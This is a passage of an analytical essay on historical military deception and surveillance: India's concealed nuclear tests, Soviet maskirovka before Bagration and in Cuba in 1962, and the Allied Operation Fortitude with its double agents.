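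Assumptions like these also affect how closely an observer watches. American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly, because they gave priority to so-called rogue states and to places where American troops were deployed. They also collected far more imagery than they could analyze. Best observes that officials find it easier to justify an expensive satellite than the analysts needed to study its images. India's reassurances encouraged Washington to keep treating the country as a low priority, which may have protected the site as much as the camouflage did.

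Clark thinks India reinforced the assurances with a diversion. India was about to test a short-range anti-aircraft missile at Chandipur, on India's east coast, far from Pokhran. By his account, it moved extra equipment to the range to make the launch look like a test of the Agni, a much longer-range missile that the United States watched closely. American satellites then reportedly concentrated on Chandipur and gave Pokhran little or no coverage.

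Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to this story. He had seen the classified record, whereas Clark relies on press reports. Jeremiah had some reason to play down a successful trick, but he freely conceded that India's secrecy had worked. The story also fits badly with the reported photographs of 8 and 11 May. Even if no satellite was moved, a diversion might still have distracted the few people who studied India. That would be hard to prove or rule out from published evidence, and the surprise can be explained without it.

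Pakistan tested its own nuclear weapons on 28 May. In the Northeast Asia Peace and Security Network's *Pentagon Spokesman's Regular Briefing* (1998), the spokesman said that the United States had monitored the preparations "very, very closely" and that there had been "no deception". American agencies could evidently follow test preparations in the region when they tried. But after 11 May everybody expected a Pakistani test, and Pakistan's prime minister was discussing the decision openly with Clinton.

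India's first nuclear test, in 1974, also surprised the United States, more than twenty years before Wisner showed the photograph. A 1972 State Department report, published by the National Security Archive (2011), had warned that a concerted Indian effort to hide test preparations "may well succeed" because American agencies gave the subject only modest priority. The official review of the 1974 failure also blamed low priority, along with poor communication between agencies.

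| Episode | How well the preparations were hidden | How closely the United States watched | Did it have warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | Kept secret | Little | No |
| India, 1995 (no test followed) | Less carefully than in 1998 | Closely | Yes |
| India, May 1998 | Very carefully | Regularly, not constantly | No |
| Pakistan, May 1998 | Hardly at all | Very closely | Yes |

In all four episodes, the observer got warning when it watched closely and not otherwise. The cases show that an adversary who knows how it is watched can defeat an inattentive observer, though the 1974 case suggests that it may not need much knowledge to do so. None of the episodes combined careful concealment with close attention, so they can't settle the argument or show what ten analysts working on Pokhran in April 1998 would have found.

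### What the 1995 protest cost

By showing the photograph, the United States may have gained a delay and lost a later warning. A rough way to compare the two is to treat a test in 1995 and a test in 1998 as equally bad. Let *p* be the chance that the protest stopped a test in 1995. Let *L* be the amount by which the disclosure reduced the chance of a warning in 1998, and let *a* be the chance that a warning would have let Washington prevent that test. Showing the photograph was then worthwhile if

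*p* > *L* × *a*

If the protest cut the chance of a later warning from 70 to 20 per cent, and a warning had a 10 per cent chance of being useful, then it lowered the chance of a useful warning by 5 percentage points. The protest was worth that loss if it had a 20 per cent chance of stopping a test, but it was a mistake if it had only a 2 per cent chance.

Jeremiah believed that American pressure had probably averted a test in 1995 and 1996. Burr's documents make this less certain. A State Department analyst judged in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" for Prime Minister Narasimha Rao to let the scientists prepare without ever authorising a test. A senior government scientist wrote at the time that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind. Rao may have been undecided, however, and the protest may have helped persuade him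 not to test. This is plausible because fear of sanctions was among his reasons for holding back, but it is a narrower claim than the usual one that Washington stopped a test.

The loss was probably small too, at least in India's case. Jeremiah thought the disclosures had hurt "a little bit", and that even with good intelligence the United States could not have talked India out of testing in 1998. Some critics of the CIA disagreed with him about that. India also had other ways to learn about the surveillance. It could compute when the satellites would pass overhead, it had read about the 1995 sighting in the *New York Times*, and according to DailyO, an Indian opinion site, it used its own satellites to learn what was visible from space.

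Showing the photograph was probably reasonable, though only by a modest margin. The calculation leaves out everyone else who might learn from such a disclosure, and Jonkers notes that the United States had by then revealed its abilities to several countries.

The reliance on imagery afterwards is harder to defend. Once India knew which signs mattered, a photograph showing no activity at Pokhran was much weaker evidence that nothing was happening, and Clark argues that analysts should have seen the danger of relying on imagery. Jeremiah similarly concluded that an observer who gives away some indicators has to find others. One possible indicator was the whereabouts of senior scientists, who repeatedly had to leave their usual jobs. India's planners seem to have worried that such absences would be noticed, since they scheduled a nuclear test around a wedding.

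## Soviet maskirovka and the attempt to close every channel

India hid a small project from an observer that was paying it little attention, but in 1944 and again in 1962 the Soviet Union tried to control what a watchful enemy could photograph, overhear or learn from spies. Probably no country was better able to close every channel at once, because the Soviet Union had trained officers in deception since the 1920s and could stop its soldiers from writing home.

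### A doctrine for every level

The Red Army took up maskirovka early because the Soviet state had just come through a civil war and had few resources, and its commanders hoped that deception would make up for what they lacked. *A Deception Primer for the Fledgling Red Army* (Glantz, 2016) describes a magazine that the Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka published in February 1923. The magazine printed drawings of camouflaged guns and dummy positions beside poems and cartoons, and its cover carried a slogan describing maskirovka as "not only the shield but also the sword" of the army. By the mid-1930s, field regulations required every operational plan to include a maskirovka plan.

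According to *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (Pirnie, 1985), the regulations of 1939 listed four methods: concealment, simulation, misinformation, and feints or demonstrations. Soviet officers used them at three levels. At the tactical level, units up to a division mostly hid their men and guns. At the operational level, armies and "fronts" (the Soviet name for groups of armies) tried to surprise the enemy with a particular offensive. At the strategic level, the Supreme High Command and the General Staff planned deceptions for whole campaigns.

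The levels depend on one another. Maier (2016) points out in *A Little Masquerade* that a strategic deception fails if the enemy can easily interpret what is happening on the ground, and that even perfect camouflage is useless if the enemy already knows the plan. One careless artillery unit could therefore damage a deception designed by the General Staff.

Soviet doctrine dealt with this by making maskirovka the commander's responsibility, as set out in the Field Regulations of 1943. After hearing suggestions from his staff, a commander made a short "decision", often a marked map with a few paragraphs, that included maskirovka. The staff then wrote the full plan from it. Putting the commander in charge was probably more important than any technique, because a camouflage officer can build dummy tanks but can't silence another unit's radios or keep pilots on the ground.

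The army took time to learn to do this well. For the first year of the war with Germany, it seldom went beyond simple camouflage. Its first planned maskirovka operation, in July 1942, used false coded radio messages and more than 800 pieces of dummy equipment to draw attention away from an attack between Rzhev and Vyazma, but the attack made only slow progress.

After the war, maskirovka came to include politics and diplomacy. Maier argues that it grew from a military tool into one for the whole government, and that its aim shifted from achieving surprise towards creating doubt. He notes that American doctrine directs deception only at enemy forces, whereas Russian practice has no rule against deceiving the country's own troops or public. Borisov reports in *Maskirovka* (2024) that Russian theorists disagree about the word, and that some want to use *obman*, or deceit, for the whole subject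 and keep *maskirovka* for concealment. The rule that every commander had to plan for maskirovka explains more than Borisov's description of it as a Russian "state of mind", which explains little because other countries deceive too.

### What the Germans saw before Bagration

In June 1944 German Army Group Centre still held Belorussia, the last large piece of Soviet territory under occupation. Operation Bagration was the Soviet plan to destroy the army group. The Germans reasonably expected the summer offensive farther south, in Ukraine. Connor (1987), in *Analysis of Deep Attack Operations*, notes that in April all five Soviet tank armies were in Ukraine, that Army Group Centre had held its ground through the winter and spring, and that its terrain hindered large tank forces. German intelligence treated the location of the tank armies as one of its best indicators of where the next offensive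 would come.

By this stage of the war, German intelligence relied mainly on radio intercepts, aerial photographs and agents in territory Germany had lost, and all three were failing. The National Interest's *Operation Bagration*, citing a book by Glantz, describes a weakened German air force, Soviet success in catching spies, and Soviet orders sent by courier. Soviet patrols also kept German scouts out of a zone 25 kilometres deep along the front.

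Behind that zone, the Soviets brought in or moved five ordinary armies, two tank armies and 210,000 replacements, and ran about 5,000 trains. Troops marched at night, and by day only small groups could move, and only in weather too bad for flying. New units kept off the radio, and their pilots were not allowed to fly over German lines, where the enemy might have shot them down and questioned them. The High Command also forbade anti-aircraft units to fire together at a single reconnaissance aircraft, presumably because heavy fire would have shown there was something to protect. In the sectors chosen for the assault, soldiers dug fortifications and laid false minefields, as if they expected to defend. At first only five people besides Stalin knew the whole plan.

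On 3 May the General Staff ordered two other fronts, one north of Belorussia and one far to the south, to simulate troop concentrations between 5 and 15 June. The southern front had to invent eight or nine divisions. It defended its dummy tanks with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols, and photographed them from the air to check how they looked. When the 5th Guards Tank Army left Ukraine for Belorussia, its staff left a script of radio messages for others to send, some deliberately in weak code. This part was not entirely effective, apparently because German agents reported the mock-ups.

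The most useful deception took almost no extra effort. The Soviets left three real tank armies in Ukraine, opposite Lvov, where they needed them anyway for an offensive in July. No agent could expose these as dummies. In Belorussia too, the Soviets let the Germans see some preparations, because hiding all of them, Connor explains, would have been as revealing as hiding none. They showed preparations for a frontal attack on the city of Vitebsk, for example, and hid those on either side of it.

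| | Army Group Centre's estimate | Actual Soviet strength |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 140 | 166, and 42 more on the southern wing |
| Tank and mechanised corps | 3 | 8 |
| Tanks | 400–1,800 | 4,000–5,200 |

The estimate of divisions was fairly good, perhaps because much of the build-up consisted of reinforcing units that the Germans already knew about. The estimate of tanks was far too low. The tank units were mostly new to the area, and the Soviets had taken the greatest care to hide them.

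The German armies at the front came closest to the truth. By 12 June the Ninth Army had identified both main attacks in its sector, and on 20 June it predicted that the attack would come on the 22nd, two days before it came. The Third Panzer Army noticed a concentration beside the main road to Minsk because a Soviet artillery corps had been careless with its camouflage. But each army thought it faced a local attack rather than part of a larger campaign.

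Higher German headquarters had a less accurate picture. In early May Foreign Armies East, the German army's intelligence branch for the Soviet front, predicted that Army Group Centre's sector would stay relatively quiet. On 20 May Hitler moved that army group's only mobile reserve, a panzer corps, to the south. On 2 June Foreign Armies East dismissed the activity in Belorussia as an apparent deception. On 20 June, two days before the first attacks, the High Command still expected the main blow in the south.

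The Soviets had not closed every channel, and true reports reached German headquarters. But the reports fitted two explanations, because preparations in Belorussia would appear whether the attack there was the main one or a diversion. Only the scale of the preparations could have shown which it was, and the Soviets had concealed that scale.

Given what the Ninth Army knew, an account from the Hoover Institution overstates the ruse's success when it says the Germans fell for it "hook, line, and sinker" and credits the Red Army with complete surprise. The historian Earl Ziemke put some of the blame on the German command, writing that it added to the Soviet deception "an almost hypnotic self-induced delusion."

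Bagration destroyed about 25 German divisions, some 350,000 men. The deception's contribution is harder to measure. Connor puts the overall Soviet advantage at three to one in men and ten to one in tanks and assault guns. Even if the German command had guessed correctly, it would have had to keep strong forces opposite the three tank armies in Ukraine. The deception probably let the Red Army win faster and with fewer Soviet losses, but it would likely have won anyway.

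After the battle, the Soviets persuaded the Germans that an officer named Heinrich Scherhorn was leading about 1,800 men home from behind Soviet lines. Scherhorn was actually in a Soviet prison camp, but, as Zimmer recounts, Germany promoted him to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross.

### The dummy tanks that convinced nobody

Bagration fixed German attention on Ukraine, which was a problem for Marshal Ivan Konev, who had to attack there three weeks later. Konev tried to persuade the Germans that he would strike on his left, in the south, while he moved his tank armies to the centre and right (Armstrong, *Soviet Operational Deception*, 1989).

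Soviet planners had a standard way to simulate a whole division, using one company of soldiers, about 100 dummy tanks, some dummy guns and a few real vehicles. One of Konev's armies set out 453 dummy tanks and 568 dummy guns. Loudspeakers played engine noise where trains delivered the dummies, and lorries dragged treetops to raise dust. In a neighbouring army, soldiers imitated a column's headlights by standing 30 to 50 metres apart along a road at night and switching on torches when a German aircraft approached.

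The Soviets later claimed that these displays had attracted 68 reconnaissance flights and 2,900 shells. But German intelligence identified no units at the false positions, and Konev admitted in his memoirs that the deception had not fully succeeded. Armstrong suggests that it may still have created enough doubt that the Germans kept two real tank armies too far south on their maps. That is possible, but the maps might have been wrong anyway, because analysts tend to leave a unit where they last saw it.

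Concealment worked much better than the dummies. The 1st Guards Tank Army, with about 346 tanks and assault guns, travelled about 225 kilometres at night from one end of Konev's line towards the other. It had arrived by 7 July, but a German map of 10 July still showed it in the south. The German High Command did not locate it correctly until 18 July, after it had broken through. The dummies had to fool pilots, agents and radio operators at the same time, while nobody was looking for the real tank army in its new area.

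Konev's front tried again that winter, before its offensive from a bridgehead over the Vistula near Sandomierz. This time it used real fighter aircraft and several rifle battalions to make the display convincing, and fifteen officers went round arranging billets for units that didn't exist. The deception only partly succeeded, because the Germans could see from the map that the bridgehead offered the best route for an advance, and a deceiver can't close that channel.

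### Operation Anadyr, channel by channel

In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of much of the United States. He planned to reveal the agreement with Cuba during a visit there in November. Clark (2021), in *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Khrushchev expected the Americans to do nothing if the missiles were ready to fire by the time they discovered them. The deployment therefore had to stay secret until the missiles were ready.

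*Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) gives the fullest account of how the Soviets tried to keep their missile deployment to Cuba secret. It relies heavily on the memoirs of General Anatoli Gribkov, one of the planners.

Five officers did the early planning for the deployment, and a colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal so that no typist would see it. Radio was the easiest channel to close. From May to October, the Soviets transmitted no messages about the deployment, even in code, and couriers carried everything by hand instead. In Cuba, Soviet units kept almost total radio silence and passed orders in person. But the Cubans were less careful, and American listeners regularly picked up clues from their conversations.

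The planners deceived their own soldiers because soldiers talk. They named the operation Anadyr after a river in the far north-east of Russia, told the troops they were going somewhere cold, and issued many units with skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. Missile engineers heard that they were taking their rockets to an Arctic island. Even a general in Cuba asked Gribkov why he had been sent winter clothing. Ship captains learned their destination from sealed envelopes they opened in the Atlantic.

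To deceive aerial observers, crews parked tractors, harvesters and ordinary lorries on the top deck and stored most military equipment below. They boarded up some of the military equipment left on deck to look like part of the ship, and shielded crated missiles and launchers with metal sheets to defeat infrared photography. The troops stayed below under tarpaulins for most of the 18-to-20-day voyage, in heat that reached 120 degrees Fahrenheit, and came up for air in small groups at night.

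The ships' papers were false as well. Captains declared much less cargo than they carried, and often gave their destination as Conakry in Guinea. In the Turkish straits, they kept the local pilots from boarding by lowering them parcels of vodka and caviar. But the false papers created a new indicator, because American analysts noticed that ships were declaring less than they could hold and that some manifests were blank.

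On land, the Soviets unloaded farm machinery by day and weapons by night. They built a wall around the docks at Mariel, and residents within a mile of the waterfront had to leave their homes. Missiles travelled inland at night under canvas. The escorts wore Cuban uniforms and gave commands in Spanish, while newly arrived troops wore civilian clothes. Some of the missile specialists had come as "irrigation specialists" and had to ask actual irrigation specialists on their flight what the job involved.

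Diplomats repeated the story to top American officials. On 4 September the Soviet ambassador assured Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, that there would be no offensive weapons in Cuba. In July Khrushchev had also asked Washington to stop flying over Soviet ships, for the sake of better relations.

Together, these measures hid a great deal. By late October, about 41,900 Soviet military personnel were in Cuba, roughly four times the American estimate.

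### True reports from distrusted sources

The planners could not silence everyone who lived beside a Cuban road. The missile carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes, and at least one peasant's shack had to be removed so they could make a tight turn. Cubans were bound to talk about it, and thousands of them had relatives in Florida.

According to Hansen, Soviet and Cuban intelligence responded by leaking accurate information about the deployment to exile groups and newspapers in Miami that the CIA did not trust. Starting in June, Cuban intelligence had also intercepted and held some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and it let them through in late September. The CIA ignored the letters, as Havana had expected.

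Leaking the truth through exiles can work because they had reported missiles in Cuba before there were any. Analysts would have expected such reports whether or not missiles had arrived, so the likelihood ratio of another report was close to 1. True reports could not change that unless analysts could tell them from the rest. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency received about 3,500 human reports of missiles before the crisis, and John McCone, the CIA director, later estimated that six were accurate. Others described Mongolians and Chinese troops. Leaking the truth may also have discredited it in advance, because an analyst who later heard it from a better source would already have associated it with cranks.

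The evidence for the scheme is thin. The accounts of both the leaks and the 17,000 letters come from one former Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, and Hansen warns that Amuchastegui's was the only published account by such an officer. Clark also describes the leaks but cites Hansen, so Clark is not a second source. An intelligence officer has some reason to present his service as clever. Even if Amuchastegui was right about the letters, the CIA might have ignored the exiles without Havana's involvement.

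The method also carries a risk for the deceiver. Six accurate reports in 3,500 give an observer no reason to believe in missiles, but they may be quite useful for choosing where to photograph. If the observer's camera is reliable, it can check a location without trusting the person who reported it.

### The view from above

The launch sites had almost nothing to hide them from aircraft. They had no fences or walls, and the sparse Cuban woods could not cover them. The SS-4, the first type of missile to arrive, needed large concrete slabs, several buildings, fuel trucks and hundreds of metres of thick cable. The Soviets also laid out the sites in their standard pattern, which American analysts knew.

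Some planners had foreseen the problem. Anastas Mikoyan, the first deputy prime minister, thought the commander of the rocket forces was a fool for believing he could place the missiles secretly. Another official claimed the missiles would blend in with the palm trees, which Gribkov thought only someone without military experience could believe. Hansen finds no sign that anyone effectively challenged the optimists. Secrecy probably contributed, because so few people were allowed to read the plan that few could criticize it. It also seems to have kept out specialists, since Hansen thinks the operation would have gone better with maskirovka officers in every unit in Cuba.

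On 14 October an American U-2 flew over San Cristobal, in western Cuba, and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next day analysts identified an SS-4 missile site. The Soviets began to camouflage the missiles only after President John F. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. They then spread nets over the missiles and smeared the canvas with mud.

The photographs alone settled the matter because a missile site has no innocent explanation. One open channel may not be enough when the evidence is ambiguous, as with troops who might be on exercise. The photographs also protected Washington from further lies, such as Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko's assurance to Kennedy in person on 18 October that Soviet aid was purely defensive. The Soviets had no feedback showing that their story had already failed.

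Clark credits two earlier sightings of freighters with prompting the flights that found plain evidence of the missiles in Cuba. In mid-September the *Poltava* was on its way to the island, and it was the kind of large-hatched ship the Soviets usually used to carry missiles. On 28 September, photographs of another freighter showed crates that matched those used for Il-28 bombers.

The delay was also almost long enough. The first missiles landed on 8 September, 36 days before the U-2 found them, and the first warheads arrived on 4 October. Clark counts the case as an intelligence success because Washington could act before the missiles were operational, but the margin was narrow. Of the 36 SS-4s in Cuba in late October, about half were ready for fuelling, which took 18 hours, though none had been programmed for flight.

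The longer a secret has to last, the more likely an observer is to discover it. If an observer has a one-in-four chance each week of photographing a site and recognising it, the secret has a 75 per cent chance of lasting one week, 24 per cent of lasting five, and 8 per cent of lasting nine. The 5th Guards Tank Army reached Belorussia only about a week before Operation Bagration, so the Soviets could tolerate a few gaps in their concealment. In Cuba they had to build fixed sites in the open and hide them from early September until some time in November, which was long enough for one uncovered channel to expose them.

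### A post-mortem without deception

In February 1963 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by James Killian, reported that the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba had been a "near-total intelligence surprise". It criticised the agencies for failing to give senior officials a cumulative picture of the indicators and for not revising a mistaken estimate of 19 September. The ten-page report does not mention Soviet denial or deception.

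The omission is striking, but the report's criticisms were fair. American analysts had judged four times in nine months that the Soviets were in Cuba to deter an invasion. The Soviet Union had never placed nuclear weapons outside its direct control, and the analysts assumed it would continue to act as it had. That assumption was sensible, but it would have misled them even if the Soviets had not lied.

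Hansen thinks that analysts trained to expect deception would probably have found the missiles long before the U-2 photographed them. They might have asked why so many ships were declaring less cargo than they could carry. But suspicion can also mislead analysts, as Handel warned, and as it did when Foreign Armies East dismissed the preparations for Bagration. The Americans would have done better to ask which channel the Soviets were least able to control. That channel was aerial photography, because the missiles stood on concrete slabs in open country, and the Americans could have flown over the island sooner.

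## Operation Fortitude and knowledge of what the enemy believed

The British and American officers who hid the plan for the Normandy landing of June 1944 could read many of the German radio messages that passed on their lies. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, calls this a "closed loop" and thinks it is why the deception went so well. If he is right, a deceiver who can't see what the observer believes will struggle to keep a false story going. The Soviets were in that position in October 1962, when their foreign minister repeated the cover story about Cuba to President Kennedy three days after American analysts had identified the missiles. Tavares's explanation is plausible but hard to prove from this case, because the Allies also controlled most of what the Germans saw, and the Germans already half believed the story.

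### A story that the landing would not disprove

Everyone expected the Allies to invade France in 1944. Their overall deception plan, Bodyguard, aimed to make Germany put its forces where they would interfere least with the real landings, according to *What's the context* (2014), a British government history post. Fortitude was the part that covered north-western Europe. In Fortitude North, an invented British Fourth Army in Scotland threatened Norway. In Fortitude South, the First United States Army Group (FUSAG) threatened the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England. General George Patton commanded FUSAG, which mixed real formations, such as the First Canadian Army, with imaginary ones.

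The Allies wanted the Germans to believe that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais about 45 days after a landing in Normandy. After the landing, the Allies would present it as a diversion meant to draw German reserves away from Calais.

Most cover stories collapse when the attack begins, but Fortitude's included a landing in Normandy as a diversion, so the Germans could go on believing it after the landing. A landing there was about equally likely under the cover story and the real plan. The Germans could tell the two apart only by the number of troops the Allies had left in England, so Fortitude depended on the German count of Allied divisions.

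### Who controlled each channel

MI5, the British security service, controlled every known German agent in Britain. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo. Before the British took him on, he had spent nine months in Lisbon inventing reports "from England" with the help of a map, a tour guide and a dictionary of military terms. By 1944 he claimed to run 27 sub-agents, none of whom existed. Roman Garby-Czerniawski, a Polish air force officer codenamed Brutus, claimed to be a liaison officer at FUSAG's headquarters.

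According to Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*, Garbo reported to German intelligence in Madrid, Brutus to Paris, and a third agent, Tate, to Hamburg. MI5 controlled all three agents, but their reports would have looked like independent confirmation to anyone in Berlin who compared them. After the war, British intelligence concluded that the German picture of the invasion armies was "almost entirely" the work of Garbo, Brutus and their associates. The British services had some reason to flatter their own agents, but the other channels seem to have contributed less.

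The Allies controlled what German radio operators could hear, but they could not control whether anyone was listening. In Scotland, about two dozen older officers imitated the radio traffic of a whole army, using an easily broken cipher and requesting crampons and ski bindings. When real units moved to the ports, they stopped transmitting, and small teams kept sending messages from the units' old positions. Tavares notes that the German army in Norway had sent listening units to Finland to work against the Russians, so some of the intended listeners did not hear the false traffic. German maps still showed a large force in Scotland, probably because the agents had also reported it.

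Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away. Too few flights got through to give an up-to-date picture of the camps, according to *Allied Deception Prior to D Day* (Osprey Publishing, 2019), an extract from an atlas by Steven Zaloga. Very few German observers could therefore have seen the inflatable tanks that people now associate with Fortitude. A photograph of one appears at the head of *A Bodyguard of Lies* (Micallef, 2019), as it does in many popular accounts, but the planners of Fortitude North decided they did not need elaborate visual tricks. In the south they put out dummy landing craft in case an aircraft got through. These were so light that wind and rain turned many of them over, according to *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*. The dummies were a useful precaution, but they contributed little to what the Germans believed.

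Diplomats were harder to control. On 17 April Britain stopped foreign embassies from sending uncensored messages, which closed a channel but also gave Hitler a clue to the timing of the landing. According to HistoryNet's account of the landing, he remarked in early May that the British could keep up such measures for only six to eight weeks. Counted from 17 April, that period would end between 29 May and 12 June, and the landing came on 6 June. The Allies also used neutral observers. At the end of May, they sent an actor who resembled General Montgomery, the commander of the landing forces, to Gibraltar, where the Spanish were watching the airfield.

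The Allies had no such control over German sources abroad. A spy known as Cicero had been selling Germany photographs of top-secret British papers, including the minutes of Allied conferences. *Report No. 40*, a Canadian Army history based on German records, suggests that Cicero was the reason Hitler, on 4 March, named Normandy and Brittany as the most threatened sectors, but acknowledges that the evidence is slender.

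### Garbo's report of 9 June

Garbo's most famous message relied on false information that the Germans had been collecting for months. In late April, he reported that two American divisions, the 6th Armored and the 28th, had moved to the Dover area. Both divisions existed, but one was in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. Brutus reported the same move a few days later, and German intelligence considered it confirmed. The Germans added many such details to their map of Allied forces, most of them about units that did not exist. Tavares takes the episode of the two divisions from Colonel Roger Hesketh's official history of Fortitude, which was written at the end of the war and remained secret throughout his lifetime.

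The British also let Garbo warn Germany of the landing a few hours before it began. They timed the message to arrive too late to help, and Madrid delayed it further by not forwarding it until 6.08 a.m. County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) says his handlers weren't listening when he called, while Tavares blames slow decoding. The delay probably helped the British, because Garbo could show that he had tried to warn Germany in time.

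Just before midnight on 8 June, Garbo sent the message that historians usually date to the 9th. He said he had consulted his agents and concluded that Normandy was a diversion, "in view of the strong troop concentrations" in south-east and eastern England, and that the next attack would probably fall on the Pas de Calais. He was arguing from the Germans' own count of divisions, which they had based largely on his and Brutus's reports.

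Madrid radioed the message to Berlin, and General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations at the German High Command, gave it to Hitler by 10 p.m. on 9 June. By 7.30 the next morning, Hitler had cancelled the orders sending the 1st SS Panzer Division to Normandy.

Tavares's own account casts doubt on his claim that the message's effect "can be wholly attributed" to German trust in Garbo. Karl Heinz Kraemer, a German agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control, had reached the same conclusion from talking to Swedish officers. Another German agent in Stockholm predicted landings in Norway and Denmark within days. Garbo was clearly influential. According to FAS's *Fortitude South*, Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports by name. But Hitler had several reports pointing the same way when he changed his mind, and we can't tell whether he would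 have changed it without Garbo's.

### What the decrypts told the Allies

Even without codebreaking, a double agent provides some feedback. Garbo's handlers sent him questionnaires, which showed what they didn't know, and they thanked him warmly. But a handler's satisfaction is weak evidence of what the high command believes. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* describes German intelligence officers who lived comfortably in neutral capitals, fiddled their expenses and felt they justified their posts if they sent home some kind of information. Such men had little reason to question a productive source.

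The British could read the Enigma messages that German intelligence stations sent to Berlin, so they could compare what Garbo had sent with what Madrid passed on and how Berlin assessed it. When the Germans doubted a report, Garbo could blame one of his invented sub-agents and then say that the man had fallen fatally ill or been arrested. The agents could also add detail to reports the Germans believed. For instance, the British learned from the decrypts that the Germans thought a full British army and an American corps were in Scotland. Garbo's network then placed the army's headquarters in Edinburgh, and Brutus described the badges of its units.

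The British did not always read the messages as fast as the Germans did, although Tavares says they did. Of the naval messages of 6 June that Bletchley Park has published, several reached the Admiralty about two and a half hours after interception, and one took almost twelve hours. These delays were still short enough for a deception that lasted weeks.

The Allies could also read the telegrams of the Japanese ambassador in Berlin. According to Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler*, Hitler told the ambassador on 27 May that he expected the invasion in the Pas de Calais and would not move troops from there even if a preliminary attack came in Normandy or Brittany. This was almost exactly what Fortitude was meant to make him believe.

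Two days later, the weekly British summary of German expectations warned that German troops were moving towards Cherbourg, and that the Germans might regard the area as "perhaps even the main" point of attack. The warning was at least partly right. *Report No. 40* describes Hitler demanding reinforcements for the Cherbourg peninsula throughout early May, while Jodl told Rundstedt's headquarters that the peninsula would be the first Allied target. Eisenhower's air commander wanted to cancel the parachute drops, but Eisenhower refused. The Allies had excellent feedback on what the Germans believed but could do little with it, because they had no time to build a new cover story.

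After the landing, the summaries were reassuring. On 19 June the Germans still expected an attack on the Pas de Calais, and on 10 July they expected it in the second half of the month. The 24 July summary reported no considerable transfer of troops away from Calais.

The decrypt of Garbo's message of 9 June proved only that German intelligence in Madrid thought the message worth sending to Berlin, though the BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes it as proof that the Germans had fallen for the ruse. The troops that stayed near Calais were better evidence of success, although the troops might have stayed because the Allies had bombed the roads and railways.

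The Allies also wasted effort when they had no feedback. In late 1943 they sent Patton on conspicuous visits to Corsica, Malta and Cairo, assuming that Germany would watch him. HistoryNet's account of his travels finds no evidence in German intelligence records that anybody paid attention. Germany did notice that he was in England in March 1944, but the Allies had only guessed that it would.

### Counting divisions that did not exist

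Sources disagree about both the German estimates and the true numbers, partly because American and Canadian divisions were still arriving.

| Source | Date in 1944 | German estimate of Allied divisions | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavares | January | 55 | 37 |
| Tavares | May | 79 | 52 |
| Osprey Publishing | 31 May | 79 | About 38 |
| HistoryNet | 1 June | 89 | 47 |

The Germans counted 18 Allied divisions too many in January, and between 27 and 42 too many by the start of June. In Zaloga's account, Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence branch for the western front, correctly located about 27 of the 38 real divisions. But it also listed more than 40 that did not exist, and it had no reliable way to tell the real divisions from the false ones.

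Some of the exaggeration may have come from inside German intelligence. Warfare History Network reports that Colonel Alexis von Roenne, the head of Foreign Armies West, submitted an inflated total of 89 divisions, and that the SD, the SS intelligence service, accepted it instead of halving it. Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* goes further, claiming that he secretly opposed Hitler and had been inflating the figures since 1943 to mislead him. If either account is true, Fortitude gets credit for an error that its planners only partly caused.

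Shipping was a better guide than divisions to whether the Allies could make a second landing, because it was the tighter limit. The German naval command in the west estimated that the Allies could land about eight divisions with ordinary assault ships, and up to 17 if they had 220 large tank-landing ships, but it had little idea how many of those they had. About eight divisions' worth of troops landed on the first day. On the navy's lowest estimate, that took all the Allies' assault shipping, and a second invasion would have to wait until the ships were free. The naval command had also doubted the agents' reports of shipping in south-east England, and judged correctly that most of the shipping was around Portsmouth or to the west. But neither Berlin nor Rundstedt's headquarters took much notice of the navy.

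### How much difference it made

Montgomery wrote that the deception played a "vital part" in Normandy, as Dyck notes in Warfare History Network. Most historians have agreed. Tavares counts seven divisions that stayed near Calais when they could have gone to Normandy. Allied intelligence calculated beforehand that if Germany recognised Normandy as the main attack and reacted at once, it could concentrate 31 divisions there within a month, faster than the Allies could build up their own forces.

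Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* (2007) that the landing would have succeeded even without Fortitude. *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (Maxmin, 2016) summarises her reasons. The Germans already expected the attack at Calais before Fortitude began, their generals' disagreement about where to put the reserves left Normandy unprepared, and Allied aircraft would have prevented an effective counter-attack. HistoryNet's review of her book stresses the bombing of the French transport network, which might have kept the troops at Calais from reaching Normandy in time even if they had been ordered there.

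The transport argument is strong for the first days and weaker for the following weeks. If each of the seven divisions had only a 30 per cent chance of arriving while the beachhead was still vulnerable, Fortitude saved the Allies from facing about two extra divisions, on average, at that stage. But broken bridges only delay an army, and most of the seven would probably have arrived by mid-July. By then they could not have driven the Allies into the sea, but they could still have made the campaign longer and bloodier.

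Barbier's argument about existing beliefs is less damaging to Fortitude than it seems, because the plan was meant to reinforce what the enemy already thought, and by May that belief needed reinforcing. Hitler was sending troops to Normandy, and on 29 May Rundstedt reported that the bombing of the Seine bridges might indicate an Allied landing there. Fortitude didn't prevent any of this, but it seems to have preserved the narrower belief that a larger attack would follow whatever happened in Normandy.

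Her argument about the generals is stronger. Field Marshal Rommel wanted to defeat the invasion on the beaches, Rundstedt wanted a mobile reserve inland, and Hitler kept the important decisions for himself, none of which the double agents caused.

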